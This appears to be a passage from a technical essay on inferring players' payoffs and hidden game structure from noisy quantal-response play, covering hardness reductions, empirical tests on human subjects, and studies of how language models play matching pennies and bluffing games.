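A known succinct structure would make the problem much smaller, although neither paper uses one. In a graphical game where each of the thirty drivers has three neighbours, a driver's list of differences has only eight entries. The moderator would need eight distributions to find their signs and seven binary searches to find their ratios. With ten steps per search, each driver would need 78 distributions, and all thirty would need 2,340. A moderator using payments would study 240 combinations of a driver and its neighbours' actions, instead of 16 billion combinations of a driver and everyone else's actions.

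## Whether noisy play removes the hardness

Wu and colleagues present noisy responses as a way around two kinds of negative result, which they call statistical and computational hardness. Noise does help with the statistical kind. But their theorems, like those of Haghtalab and colleagues and Liao and colleagues, assume that the observer knows the structure, and such an observer can already rationalize exact equilibria in polynomial time. None of these papers addresses whether noise also helps an observer who has to find the structure.

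### Too little information or too much computation

When the structure is known, the main problem with exact play is a lack of information, not of computing power. Logit play adds information and barely changes the calculation. If player i plays action a with probability p_i(a) in a quantal response equilibrium, the linear program's inequality for actions a and b becomes an equation:

Σ [π(o | a) − π(o | b)] · v_i(o) = (1/λ) · log(p_i(a) / p_i(b)).

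As before, v_i(o) is one of the player's parameters and π(o | a) is the probability that it counts when the player chooses a. The coefficients are the same as in the linear program, so the observer can compute them in polynomial time in any game with the equilibrium summation property. The observer still needs the outcome matrix to do so. (This equation follows directly from the logit formula, although the papers on logit play don't state it for succinct games in general.)

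| Task | Main obstacle with exact play | With logit play |
|---|---|---|
| Find some payoffs that fit, structure known | None: polynomial time | Still polynomial time |
| Single out the true payoffs, structure known | Information: many payoffs usually fit | Possible up to shifts and the scale set by λ, if play varies enough |
| Find a good commitment against an unknown follower | Information: can take exponentially many tries | As many commitments as the leader has actions, if the leader sees exact response probabilities |
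| Find payoffs and structure across many games | Computation: NP-hard | The 2015 instances become easy, but the general problem is still NP-hard |

The last row rests on two arguments that are worked out below and do not come from the literature.

### The hard instances with logit players

In the instances that Kuleshov and Schrijvers construct from a 3-SAT formula, one of three players in each game has an edge to player 0. Player i gains D_i by playing T instead of F when the edge is absent, and E_i when it is present. A logit player therefore plays T with probability 1/(1 + exp(−λD_i)) without the edge and 1/(1 + exp(−λE_i)) with it. These are the only two frequencies possible for player i, because player 0 has only one action and nobody has any other neighbour.

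Every variable is missing from at least two clauses. In the games for those clauses, no candidate graph gives player i the edge, so the observer sees how often player i plays T without it. If player i plays T at a different rate in another game, player i must have the edge in that game.

In the earlier example with four clauses, suppose that the edge goes to players 1, 4, 6 and 3 in turn. Let λ = 1, E₁ = E₄ = E₆ = 1, E₃ = −1, and D_i = 0 for every i. The table shows how often each player plays T, with the three candidates for the edge in bold.

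| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 | Player 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | **73%** | **50%** | **50%** | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Game 2 | **50%** | 50% | 50% | **73%** | **50%** | 50% |
| Game 3 | 50% | **50%** | 50% | **50%** | 50% | **73%** |
| Game 4 | 50% | 50% | **27%** | 50% | **50%** | **50%** |

The observer can read off the graph for each game without searching through the 81 combinations, and doesn't need to know λ.

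If E_i equals D_i, the edge has no visible effect on play. When no candidate in a game departs from their usual frequency, the observer can assign the edge to any candidate whose frequency never changes. The only exception is a candidate who always plays T half the time, because they would be indifferent with or without the edge, and the non-indifference condition forbids this. If two candidates depart in the same game, or one player departs to two different frequencies, no explanation fits. These checks take polynomial time even when there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible structures.

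These instances are easy because of how logit players act when indifferent, not because of the amount of noise. The hardness proof needs players who are indifferent without the edge but always play T in one game and always play F in another. Exact equilibrium allows this because an indifferent player may choose any action. An indifferent logit player chooses each action half the time, however large λ is. As λ goes to infinity and the noise vanishes, the frequencies approach 0% or 100% with the edge and stay at 50% without it, so the edge becomes even easier to detect.

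The reduction therefore fails for logit players. They never produce the record that encodes the formula, and to write down a suitable logit record, one would first have to decide which player has the advantage in each game, which requires a satisfying assignment.

With real data, the observer has to estimate the frequencies. By a standard bound on sampling error, about 350 repetitions of each game are enough to find every edge with 95% probability, for 100 games with λ = 1 and payoffs like those in the example. If λ were 0.1, the frequencies would be 52.5% and 47.5% instead of 73% and 27%, and the bound would rise to about 30,000 repetitions of each game.

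### Why the general problem is still hard

In this example, the observer has some games in which player i certainly lacks the edge, and these serve as a reference point. For a different set of games without such a reference point, the problem is NP-hard even with exact logit frequencies.

We add three players, A, B and C, who have one action each. Every other player stands for a variable and can play T or F. Such a player's gain from playing T instead of F may depend on whether their only neighbour is A, B or C, but for a given neighbour the gain is the same in every game.

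Each variable is represented by two games. The variable's player plays T three-quarters of the time in the first game and half the time in the second. In both games, the candidate graphs link this player to either A or B. The neighbour can't be the same in both, because the same neighbour would give the player the same gain and therefore the same frequency of T. So either A is the neighbour in the first game and B in the second, which stands for "true", or the reverse, which stands for "false".

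The construction then adds one game for each clause, in which the clause's three players all play T three-quarters of the time. Each of these games has three candidate graphs, one per literal. Each graph links that literal's player to A if the variable is plain and to B if it is negated, and links the other two players to C. A link to C can always go with three-quarters, so it imposes no restriction. For the clause (x₁ or not x₂ or x₃), the second graph links player 2 to B, and it fits only if B goes with three-quarters for player 2, which means x₂ is false.

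Players with no role in a game have no neighbours and play T half the time. Some choice of graphs and payoffs then explains all the frequencies if and only if the formula is satisfiable. An observer who knew the graphs could find the payoffs by taking logarithms, so the hardness again comes from the hidden structure.

A few games in which the observer knows that a player's neighbour is A would help, because they would show which frequency goes with A and so fix the truth value of the player's variable. More data wouldn't help, because the reduction already gives the observer the exact frequencies. A tolerance for small errors wouldn't help either unless it is at least 1/8, since no frequency is less than 1/8 from both one half and three-quarters.

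When players in a single game are in a quantal response equilibrium, their play doesn't show who influences whom. They randomize independently, so the record contains only each player's own action frequencies. Any candidate graph fits these frequencies if each player's payoff from an action is the logarithm of that action's frequency, divided by λ, whatever the neighbours do. Payoffs that explain the data are therefore trivial to find. The voting models of Ghoshal and Honorio avoid this problem because their noise scatters play around several equilibria, which leaves the senators' votes correlated.

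A brief search found no published theorem on recovering payoffs and structure together under quantal response. *Provable Sample Complexity Guarantees for Learning of Continuous-Action Graphical Games* (2020) gives a method for recovering the exact graph of an n-player game using on the order of d³ log n samples, where d is the largest number of players who influence any one player. However, its players choose continuous actions and don't follow a quantal response model.

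### Can quantal response explain anything?

What an observer learns from noisy play depends on the observer's assumptions about the noise. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, prove that without strong assumptions, quantal response equilibrium can fit any behaviour in any finite game, as long as every action has positive probability.

The logit formula assumes that players' errors about their payoffs are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, while the general model requires only that the errors have mean zero. The theorem still holds if the model also requires the errors to be independent but lets their distributions differ, or requires them to share a distribution but lets them be dependent.

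Their proof for two actions applies to the crossing. Suppose a driver would gain 1 by going but stops 90% of the time. This could happen if the driver overestimates the payoff from stopping by 1.5 nine times out of ten and underestimates it by 13.5 the rest of the time. The average error is zero, and stopping looks better 90% of the time. A similar distribution of errors would produce the same behavior if the gain from going were 100, or if going were worse than stopping. Haile and colleagues conclude that in a single game, "the data contain no information whatsoever about underlying payoffs".

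They take this as a reason to state the extra assumptions explicitly, not to abandon quantal response. The logit formula is a strong assumption. When the payoffs are known, as in most experiments, varying λ usually traces out only a curve of possible behaviour. In the inverse problem, however, the payoffs can be chosen freely, so even the logit model can fit any single game exactly. The model becomes testable only if the payoffs have few parameters or stay the same across several games.

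Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, replied to an early draft by restricting the response rule directly. Every action must have positive probability, and the probabilities must change smoothly with expected payoffs. An action must become more likely when its expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, and actions with higher expected payoffs must be more likely than those with lower ones.

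This last condition is a more cautious basis for recovering payoffs than the logit formula. If a driver goes more than half the time, the observer concludes that going is better on average, but not by how much. Such conclusions are linear inequalities like those for exact equilibria, so a linear program can find payoffs that fit when the structure is known.

Haile and colleagues favour comparing behaviour across games. If the error distribution doesn't change when the payoffs do, quantal response makes predictions that can fail. For example, removing one of a player's actions can't make any remaining action less likely, provided the opponents' play doesn't change. Both arguments about hidden graphs above similarly require a fixed rule, but any such rule works if a larger gain always means a higher frequency. If the errors could change freely from game to game, every choice of graphs would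 fit.

### How well the logit model fits people

Early studies often found that logit quantal response equilibrium fitted laboratory play much better than Nash equilibrium, but they typically estimated a new λ for each version of a game. Haile and colleagues cite several papers in which a single error distribution did poorly across games, and some that suggest the distribution varies with the size of the stakes. Combining records from several games with one λ would therefore distort the recovered payoffs.

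*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2016) tests quantal response across games without assuming a particular error distribution. With two actions, the test checks that an action never becomes less likely when its expected advantage grows. The paper applies the test to an experiment on variants of matching pennies, where one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by not matching. The test rejected quantal response for the pooled data, but when participants were tested individually, more than half were consistent with it. Because the test takes money as the payoff, a rejection could also mean that some participants dislike risk.

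Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024) relax that assumption too in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*. They prove that play across games can determine both the error distribution and how a player values money, provided neither changes between games and the prizes vary enough. Their result is the strongest reply to Haile and colleagues, although it also relies on known structure, because the experimenter knows how much money each outcome pays.

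In an experiment in Vienna, 100 people each played 200 rounds of matching pennies, with prizes that changed from round to round. The table shows the share of participants for whom the test rejected quantal response at the 5% level.

| Assumptions | Rejected for |
|---|---|
| Logit errors, payoff equals money | 70% |
| Only one of these assumptions | About 50% |
| Neither assumption | 30% |

With only 200 choices per person, the test tends to reject too often, so the true shares may be lower. In the pooled data, Hoelzemann and colleagues rejected quantal response under every set of assumptions. But the versions with flexible errors achieved more than 90% of the possible improvement on random guessing, so the model was a good approximation, though not exact.

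The estimated errors were very small or very large more often than the logit model predicts. Participants also favoured whichever action was at the top of the screen, as if it were worth about €3 more. An observer who used the logit formula would mistake this bias for a preference.

Differences between people are another source of error, because a group of logit players with different values of λ doesn't behave like a single logit player. Suppose half of a group has λ = 1 and the other half has λ = 5. The group chooses the better of two actions 86% of the time when it is better by 1 and 94% of the time when it is better by 2. An observer who applied the logit formula to the group would conclude that the second gap was 1.5 times the first, although it is twice the first.

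### How well it fits language models

Language models can look like noisy human players even when their choices have little to do with the kind of noise in the logit model. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six current models on a version of matching pennies in which one outcome pays the row player k times the base prize. In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses Top half the time whatever k is. When k was 8 and the models reasoned step by step, they chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of their replies, close to the 96% for people in an earlier experiment.

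The frequencies were a poor measure of payoffs, however. When k was 2, Google's Gemma 4 chose the action listed first in all 1,440 replies as the row player. It appeared indifferent when averaged over both listing orders, because it chose each action half the time, but appeared to have an overwhelming preference under either order alone. Labels also affected choices when the models answered without reasoning. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose an action 48 percentage points more often when it was labeled Z than when it was labeled W.

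Some models came close to equilibrium when given a random number generator, but their play would mislead a logit observer in a different way. When k is 8, the column player should choose Left one time in eight, even though Left and Right have the same expected payoff against an opponent who mixes evenly. A logit observer would infer a clear preference for Right.

*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) compares the logit model with one that allows players' actions to be correlated. The correlated model fitted human play in twelve games better, and it also fitted better overall when OpenAI's GPT-5 models played each other. The logit model fitted better in human–AI games that the researchers constructed by treating the players' choices as independent. The correlated model has a separate tolerance for each action of each player, and so has more freedom to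 fit the data.

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* tested several quantal response models on a bluffing game and found that none predicted a language model's later choices better than its own average bluffing rate did. The paper also notes that the estimated λ depends partly on the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks its words. Changing the wording of the game raised GPT-4o-mini's bluffing rate from 8% to at least 65%, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59%.
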